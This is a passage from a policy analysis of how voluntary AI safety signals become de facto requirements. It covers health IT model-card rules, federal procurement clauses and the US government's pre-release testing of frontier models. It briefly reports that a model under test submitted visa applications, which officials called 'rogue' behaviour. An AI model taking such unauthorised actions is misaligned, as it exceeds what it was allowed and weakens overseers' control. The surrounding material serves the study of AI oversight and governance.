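Several developers also publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but each company can change its own policy. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two months earlier, Google had revised its AI principles, dropping a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

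OpenAI's clause can reverse the unraveling process. In the five-vendor example, each disclosure makes it harder for the remaining vendors to stay silent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, when one firm drops a safeguard, the next is permitted to do the same.

A developer may revise a policy because it has learned that a safeguard was useless or that it had misjudged a threat, so a revision is not necessarily a retreat. But outsiders have little say in whether it is one. Someone who merely read the old policy on a website could not insist on it, as a customer with the policy written into a contract could. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and US medical-device regulation. Rost considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six, but included them because they govern the most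 capable systems in practice. Rost was the only rater and offers the findings as hypotheses.

### A model card that hospitals could count on for two years

US health software shows that even a signal with legal force can weaken. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. A vendor that refused certification would have had few hospitals to sell to. Certification lets software qualify for incentives in federal programs, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

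ONC used this leverage to demand disclosure about AI. It issued the HTI-1 rule on December 13, 2023, according to the legal news site Mondaq. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

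Within a year ONC proposed to abolish both duties (Federal Register, 2025). Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information. ONC had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one attribute. In 2023 it had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no sign of such benefits. ONC also said that the rule bound certified vendors but not other technology companies with similar products, and that it lacked the authority to fix this disparity. President Trump had also revoked the executive orders that ONC cited when it adopted the rule.

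The lack of evidence that hospitals used the model cards is a weaker argument against them than it looks. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital committee that reads a card before a purchase leaves no public trace. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. Part of ONC's evidence on clinicians' habits came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the vendors that had to produce the cards. Still, the rule's supporters did not produce a documented case of a card changing a hospital's decision, or at least none that persuaded ONC.

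The removal is now final. ONC released the new rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, with a few provisions following on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or undergo certification checks on how they manage risk. The department estimates that the entire rule will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the adoption of "a number of recommendations" that it and others had made.

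Other parts of the program proved harder to remove. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. This lends some support to the idea that requirements accumulate, since a government openly committed to deregulation kept 20 more criteria than it had planned. The model card was removed, even though The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had relayed warnings that it was the only federal transparency mandate for clinical AI inside certified records.

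A hospital that wants the information can still require it in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and request it again with every model update. The card could become a de facto requirement without ONC if enough hospitals do this, but if few do, ONC's doubts about its value will look better founded.

### What separates the two groups

A signal seems to last better when the body that demands it also relies on it, or at least needs it on file. In 2025 the same administration both told federal agencies to request model cards when they buy large language models and proposed to stop requiring them in health software. The agencies request the information for their own purchases, while the health software regulator had demanded it on behalf of hospitals and could not show that the hospitals used it. In the court cases about burners and copper fittings, the gas utilities and the German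 water industry also acted on the seal or certificate themselves.

A signal is more likely to harden if that body can withhold something. The White House could not withhold sales or licenses from a company that broke its commitments, and the best-kept promises were those that customers rewarded anyway. ONC's leverage came from the certificate as a whole, so when it removed the model card from the certification requirements, vendors could drop the card and keep every benefit of being certified.

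Who controls a signal's wording also matters. Radiant Burners could not satisfy Peoples Gas with a seal of its own design, whereas an AI developer can loosen its own safety policy and still comply with it. A signal needs time to become routine, too. ONC also proposed to drop a requirement that software record patients' family health history, but it expected many vendors to keep supporting the function because it had been part of the program for over twelve years. Hospitals had far less time to build their purchasing around the model card.

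These conditions fit a handful of cases, and the choice of cases can mislead. Suppose firms introduce 100 voluntary signals and ten become requirements. Someone who traces today's requirements back to their origins will find ten voluntary signals that all hardened, and may conclude that signals usually harden, when only one in ten did.

The same error distorts explanations. Suppose large buyers had requested 8 of the 10 signals that hardened and 72 of the 90 that faded. Then 8 of the 80 signals they requested hardened, as did 2 of the 20 they didn't. The rate is 10% either way, so the buyers made no difference. But someone who looked only at the signals that hardened would seem to have strong evidence that large buyers are decisive, because they had requested 8 of the 10.

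Court cases are especially prone to this bias, because a firm sues over a seal only after it has lost business for lacking one. When a signal fades, usually no one records it. A company stops updating a web page, or a buyer deletes a question. The study by Wang and colleagues is less prone to this bias, because the White House had set the list of promises before anyone knew which ones the companies would keep.

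## Purchasing by governments and large companies

Buyers can turn their preference for a safety document into an obligation for suppliers by writing it into the terms of a purchase. Suppliers accept the obligation by bidding, so no legislature has to act. The US federal government has more power to do this than an ordinary customer. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) observes that it is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. She was writing about Executive Order 14409, which called for voluntary government testing of frontier models, but the purchasing methods she describes can work for any safety signal.

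### Three routes into a contract

Congress can write a purchasing standard into a statute, as it did for accessible technology. Such a statute limits what agencies may buy, but vendors can still sell products that don't meet the standard to other customers.

The executive branch can do much the same without Congress. A president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into a memorandum, and agencies turn the memorandum into purchasing policies and contract clauses. Agencies can also issue a "deviation", which lets them depart from the acquisition regulations before formal rulemaking is complete.

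A contracting officer can also act alone, by adding a condition to one solicitation or by considering a vendor's safety testing when deciding whether the vendor is responsible enough to receive a contract. The prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, can then require the same from its subcontractors. Tillipman considers this route the least visible because the terms are scattered across thousands of solicitations and contracts.

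How a government imposes a requirement affects how much a vendor stands to lose. If the condition appears in one solicitation, the vendor risks only that sale and can decide not to bid, whereas a memorandum to all agencies puts all of its federal sales at risk.

### Floors and bid factors

A buyer can require a safety signal, so that a vendor without it cannot win, or treat it as a factor that improves a bid. Suppose an agency gives up to 60 points for technical quality and up to 40 for price. The cheapest bidder gets all 40 price points, and the others get proportionally fewer. Vendor A bids $9 million without an outside red-team report, and Vendor B bids $10 million with one. Both earn 50 technical points, so A wins by 90 to 86.

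If the agency adds five points for the report, B wins by 91 to 90. A can still win without the report by cutting its price below $8.75 million, which would cost it a little over $250,000 on this contract. If the agency makes the report a minimum requirement, A cannot win without it at any price.

Tillipman argues that a bid factor is often the more powerful form at first, because firms change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate. A bid factor can also become a floor almost unnoticed. Once every serious bidder has the report, the five points no longer separate them, and the agency can make the report compulsory without losing any of them. Firms that enter the market later then need the report to bid.

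### Accessibility, cloud services and defense contractors

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors who wanted federal business had to document how far their products conformed, and other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Section 508 therefore made commercial products more accessible too, although it did not regulate commercial sales.

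FedRAMP, the shared security review for cloud services, began in December 2011 as an OMB memorandum on how agencies should authorize those services. Passing the review soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer. A 2010 executive order set up a government-wide program for handling sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon later built a security regime for its contractors on that program, and published the first version of CMMC in January 2020. Each contract that uses CMMC specifies a level based on the sensitivity of the information the contractor will handle. Tillipman observes that contractors rarely give up government business but do fight over the terms. Their objections to CMMC narrowed it and delayed it for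 years, and the Pentagon began phasing the levels into new contracts only in November 2025.

These three histories show that purchasing can turn a voluntary framework into a requirement, but not how often this happens, because Tillipman chose frameworks that had become requirements. Congress or the executive branch started all three frameworks, whereas researchers proposed the model card and companies adopted it years before a federal purchasing memorandum mentioned it. Agencies could therefore ask for a document that the leading vendors already had.

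### What agencies must ask for

The model card entered federal purchasing through the memorandum that Vought issued on December 11, 2025, known as M-26-04. In every solicitation for a large language model, agencies must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- resources that help users work with the product, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles".

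A vendor can meet this minimum easily. A general email inbox is enough for the feedback mechanism, and Vought acknowledges that few vendors produce all three kinds of card.

Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model directly. They can request the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, the use of red-teaming to find bias, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. They can also ask whether any training happened abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

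The memorandum applied to new solicitations at once and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems and models obtained under a free open-source license are exempt, although agencies should still examine the open-source models before use. The memorandum lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

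"Must request" instructs the agency, so a vendor could in principle reply that it has no card. But agencies must also obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies with the two principles, so a vendor that sends nothing gives them little reason to approve its product. Vought adds that agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If the solicitation includes a suitable evaluation factor, a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures to compare bids, not only as a minimum requirement.

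Officials now use model cards to check whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, so a developer could satisfy them with a card that omits error rates by group, the part the format's inventors cared about most. The format has remained in use despite this change of purpose largely because a summary of training, known risks and test scores can support almost any policy on AI.

### The Energy Department's terms

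On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy turned the memorandum into an acquisition letter with a ready-made contract clause. The contractor must provide "documentation of capabilities, intended uses, limitations", known risks and, where reasonably knowable, the characteristics of the data. These make up most of a model card, although the clause never uses that term. The contractor must also supply a data card or its equivalent, keep the documents up to date for the life of the contract, and give advance notice of changes to the model that are likely to affect its safety, accuracy or neutrality.

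The department made these duties a condition of accepting and paying for the work. If a contractor falls short, officials can send a notice and set a deadline for correcting the problem. After that, they can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, terminate the contract or record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation. A recorded failure can lose the contractor more money than the contract is worth, because other agencies consult these evaluations when they choose suppliers.

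A false document also carries a legal risk. The False Claims Act penalizes firms that obtain federal money through false claims, and Tillipman warns that a prime contractor can be liable when a failure by one of its AI suppliers makes a material certification false. Prime contractors therefore have a reason to demand reliable documents from their suppliers even without a contractual requirement. The Energy Department makes this an obligation through a clause that flows down to subcontractors at every tier.

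The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function, and it may exempt common products with a minor AI feature, such as word processors. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories, because the department had not decided how to apply the policy to research.

The letter goes beyond the memorandum in two ways. It has no expiry date, so the department's clause could outlast the memorandum that prompted it. The clause also requires contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Testing for demographic bias restores some of the card's original purpose, although contractors need only report a summary of the results, and only when the government asks.

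### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its terms can reach more vendors than a single department's. GSA changed its AI clause substantially between the first draft and the final text. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft of March 6, 2026, gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. GSA dropped both terms in the June draft after contractors objected. Keeping them might have forced vendors to switch off some of their own safeguards to make a sale, so a large buyer can press suppliers for less safety as well as for more.

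The June draft also told contractors to ensure compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, whereas in March GSA had asked them only to make commercial efforts to comply. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the objectors.

GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, 2026, as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, effective October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause remains in force until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to include the clause in the November refresh of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

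*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the final version of the policy only requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

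In response to objections, GSA removed the list of Unbiased AI Principles and most references to them from its policy. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request. This fits the earlier suggestion that document requirements are easier to add than to delete, though GSA could cut only so much because a White House order still binds it to the principles.

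### Suppliers who never signed with the government

Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or a software integrator, a firm that builds a product around someone else's model. Suppose a consulting firm sells an agency a document assistant that runs on a large developer's model. The agency asks for a card describing how the developer trained and tested the model. The consulting firm doesn't have that information and has to get it from the developer, which may never have signed a federal contract.

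The June draft of the GSA clause would have applied to the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers with no government contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. BSA, a software industry association, objected that contractors cannot make requirements "flow up" to model developers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The clause would have to be written into a contract between the developer and the firm using its model, and there may not be one.

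Both associations speak for firms that would bear the cost, but their complaint is plausible because a developer loses little by refusing one small customer. If the consulting firm spends $200,000 a year on a model whose developer earns $10 billion, it provides 0.002% of the developer's revenue, and the developer can ignore its demands. The developer is less likely to ignore the combined demands of every integrator that sells to the government, and it can meet them all with a published model card at almost no extra cost. Flow-down should therefore work best for documents that developers already publish, and worst for audits or disclosures that they would have to negotiate with each customer.

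GSA partly gave way. According to Wiley, the final clause flows down to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy or operate the model. The terms on foreign ownership and control need not flow down for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Will points out that this exception does not cover models with only open weights. The prime contractor remains responsible for the clause and must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors.

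### Private buyers

A bank or hospital group can ask for a model card in its supplier questionnaire and refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer, without any executive order. Federal purchasing can prompt such requests, because a contractor that must collect AI documents for one government project may find it simpler to collect them from all its suppliers. Tillipman expects federal terms to spread in this way, even though procurement rules do not apply to purely commercial deals. Section 508 is the best precedent, since private buyers began asking for accessibility documents that the law required only for federal sales.

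Private buyers have reason to prefer a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, even though it contains little information about any one product. A purchasing department can check in a minute whether a certificate is valid, without the specialist it might need to interpret a model card.

Suppliers may even encourage the demand for certificates. Suppose a vendor answers 50 AI questionnaires a year, and each takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The vendor spends $100,000 a year on them. If buyers accepted a certificate in place of half the questions, it would save $50,000 a year. A certificate that cost $120,000 and lasted three years would pay for itself, and the vendor would have reason to urge its customers to ask for certificates. A smaller vendor with ten questionnaires would save only $10,000 a year and lose money on the same certificate.

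Outsiders cannot easily judge how far private companies' requests for certificates have become requirements. Companies publish some of their supplier terms but seldom the exceptions they grant. A survey of how often supplier questionnaires include questions about certificates would not show whether buyers drop suppliers without one or renew their contracts anyway.

### Whether anyone judges the documents

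Agencies may file these documents without reading them. Tillipman notes that agency buyers generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves. She adds that no agency wants to be responsible for choosing the model that later causes a major incident, and that a government evaluation gives both the developer and the buyer something to point to. A document can give officials this protection even if they never read it. In health software, regulators found no public evidence that anyone had opened the cards, which is another reason to doubt that agencies read these documents.

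The newer terms provide for more than filing. The Department of Energy requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before an AI system goes into operation. It has further rules for high-impact systems, which significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. The department's chief AI officer must agree in writing before a contract for one is awarded, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff must review the purchase. GSA can test models itself. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that evaluates frontier models, for help with USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI systems.

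Some of these checks are weaker than they appear. The contractor itself carries out the Energy Department's yearly re-verification, and officials see a summary only if they ask for one. GSA has reserved the right to test but has not promised to do so. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft would also have let GSA keep its benchmarks secret until it cited a biased result against a contractor. Secret benchmarks are harder to game, but they leave vendors less sure of what the government expects. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

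The Energy Department's clause dates from May and GSA's from October, so officials have had little time to enforce either. Rejected bids, correction notices and withheld payments would be better evidence of scrutiny than the number of cards on file.

A card can serve as evidence after a purchase even if nobody read it beforehand. Suppose a vendor falsely states that it tested its model for a dangerous failure, and the agency pays $5 million without checking. If the model later fails in that way, investigators can compare the written statement with the vendor's records, and the contract makes the statement material to payment. A careful vendor will therefore check its card before signing. It may also make the card vaguer, which an official who never reads the cards will not notice.

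## The "voluntary" US tests of frontier models before release

The US government also tests frontier models before release. No law requires developers to submit their models, and the executive order behind the current arrangement disclaims any licensing requirement. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted a launch at the government's request. Some critics now call the tests a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

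### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The tests began under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 with the Commerce Department's U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agreements let the institute, and later its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate the two companies' models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, according to Tillipman. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. The department had also renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

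In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May but abruptly postponed it. Tillipman writes that phone calls from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the postponement. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

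President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The final version cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer about licensing. It gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
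2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely, at a time that the order leaves open.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but the NSA isn't required to wait for a request.

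Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, although press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. In principle, a developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public.

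The order also moved the main decision from a civilian standards agency to an intelligence agency. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, though it continued testing.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, which is hard to reconcile with an online service open to anyone, so Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public use. The Fable line was back on the market by November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, as Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

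OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said that officials had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information, he told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The two accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI only shared a list of customers with officials or needed their approval for each one, which would give the government much more control.

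On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one.

Both episodes took place before officials had finished the order's voluntary framework, so they are evidence of how the government behaves toward developers, but not of how the framework works.

### An unpublished framework and a public accord

An official said in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some details reached the press after officials met technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and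 Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would not apply to a class of cheaper models with openly available weights.

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September the large companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter in Britain, where a government institute tests American models.

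In late September the administration obtained a separate set of promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation.

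The accord now has deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first board review by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the agreement to hire auditors goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which named no one to check them.

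### What a refusal would cost

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that all this amounts to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The argument depends on four premises: refusing harms a developer, the government causes that harm, officials approve a model before its release, and the developer cannot appeal.

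The companies' support for the order is the obvious objection to the first premise. OpenAI promised to comply within about a week of the signing, and both Altman and Anthropic praised the order publicly. According to Tillipman, the companies support it because they would help write the terms, a voluntary system is their best argument against a mandatory one, and they all want more federal business. Just Security adds that leading developers can use a partnership with the government to protect their position.

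If a company would have joined the tests anyway, its participation doesn't show what a company would lose by staying out. The best evidence would be a developer that refused a test and then lost something, but neither Tillipman nor the Center for American Progress names one.

Anthropic's case complicates the critics' argument. The company had let the Commerce Department test its models since 2024 and had praised the order, but the department still imposed the controls. The threat of losing its market gives a developer less reason to cooperate if it can lose that market even when it does.

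Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day in profit. Cooperating with officials delays the launch by 12 days, about as long as OpenAI waited for its go-ahead, and costs $120 million. A developer that refuses faces a 20% chance of controls that keep the model off the market for 90 days, an expected loss of $180 million. If cooperation lowers the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to $18 million. That saves $162 million, more than the delay costs. If cooperation only lowers the chance to 10%, it saves $90 million, and the developer does better by refusing.

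Developers don't know these probabilities. They may well cooperate out of caution, because a company that guesses wrong could lose its main product for months.

### Whether the government caused the cost

The export controls had their own legal basis. As Just Security explains, US export controls rest on statutes and regulations and carry civil and criminal penalties, while Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute. The Commerce Department could have restricted Mythos and Fable even if Trump had never signed the order. On this view, a developer that objects to the controls is objecting to export law, and the testing program is still voluntary.

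The Center for American Progress replies that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. It notes that OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A threat can work without being stated, and a developer worried about losing its product cares little which law officials use. But the timing is weak evidence that officials meant to link Anthropic's treatment to OpenAI's launch. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the plaintiff alleged that an official had used a meeting to offer leniency in return for cooperation. The think tank describes no comparable offer to OpenAI.

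Developers had already learned from a second dispute that they could lose government business if they quarreled with the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

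The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

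The designation shows that officials can impose a heavy penalty on a developer, and Tillipman argues that every other developer noticed. But it does not show that refusing a test brings such a penalty, because Anthropic was already taking part in the government's tests. It received the designation after insisting on limits to how the military could use its models.

Officials have since made a more direct threat. In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behavior by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but developers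 don't yet know what the penalty would be. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

### Approval before release

The order's text is the strongest evidence against the claim that officials approve releases. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would have immediately blocked any attempt.

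Under the disclaimer, officials gain no new power to license models, but they can still use powers they hold under other laws or ask a developer to delay a launch. The lack of statutory authority helps a developer only if it is willing to refuse a request and go to court. If it agrees to the request, there is no government order for a judge to strike down.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is the critics' best evidence. Officials asked the company for a different launch plan, and it complied and waited for a go-ahead. It did so reluctantly, so its general support for the order doesn't explain the delay. At least in this case, the request seems to have worked much as a requirement would.

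It was one launch, though, at a tense moment and before the framework existed. A developer may also agree to a government's request because it thinks officials could be right about the danger. Later launches would be better evidence, especially one that went ahead over an official's objection. If that developer suffered no consequences, the licensing claim would be much weaker.

If the final framework includes the reported exemption, developers of cheaper open models can ignore the process. It could then be a de facto requirement only for companies with the most capable closed models.

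### The missing appeal

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The benchmark is also classified, so a developer has little to contest. Tillipman observes that officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer cannot demand to see why the NSA designated its model. If an agency later excludes the developer from a contract, the developer can challenge the visible terms of the purchase but perhaps not the secret test behind them.

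However, Section 5(c) is a standard clause in executive orders, and it does not cancel a developer's rights under other laws. Anthropic challenged its designations in two courts and won in one. A company can generally challenge a formal decision, but it has far more difficulty challenging a request made by phone that it chose to act on.

In this respect the arrangement gives developers less protection than an ordinary license, whose applicants usually know the criteria and can appeal a refusal. A developer that has not seen the framework does not know how capable a model must be to qualify, or how long its limited launch may last. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could exploit this secrecy. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's.

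### The case for controlling release

A model that finds software flaws can help attackers and defenders equally, so it matters who gets it first. Suppose a new model can find 900 serious flaws in widely used programs, and their maintainers can fix 20 a day. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers can look for all 900. If the government has the model for 30 days first and passes on what it finds, maintainers can fix 600 in that time. They could fix the other 300 if only trusted partners had the model for the next 15 days.

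Following this logic, the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and it tells officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also argues for a federal role, stressing that the government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate.

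Even the administration's critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to judicial review. Tillipman accepts that officials must keep the test questions confidential but objects to keeping the standard secret too.

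The head start is useful only if the government passes the flaws on and attackers lack a comparable model. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep some flaws for its own use. The reported exemption for open models could be a problem, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The exemption makes sense if the exempt models are well below the danger threshold, but outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is classified.

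Reviews before release also miss accidents that happen during development. The visa applications, for example, came from a model that Anthropic was still testing. In such a case, the task force's planned reporting system would help more than a 30-day review before release.

The cyber risk is therefore a good reason for the government to examine these models early, and sometimes to delay one, but not to hide which models qualify and who may have them first. The risk also doesn't show whether the tests are voluntary, since the government could have a good reason to require them.

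### Being tested as a credential

Customers may turn pre-release testing into a de facto requirement even if officials never punish a refusal. Tillipman expects participation to carry weight with federal agencies even when no solicitation mentions it, because it can shield a buyer from blame. She distinguishes participation from the NSA's designation, which is a warning that a model is capable enough to need special handling.

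The order gives developers another reason to take part. It requires officials to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. Designation could therefore give a model a route to thousands of customers that undesignated models lack. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status, although the order sets no criteria for it.

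A separate presidential memorandum, issued within days of the order, increases the pressure on national security suppliers. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies, including contracts in which such a firm is only a subcontractor. A company that sells to these agencies has good reason to choose a model whose developer is on good terms with the government, and a record of testing is an easy sign of that.

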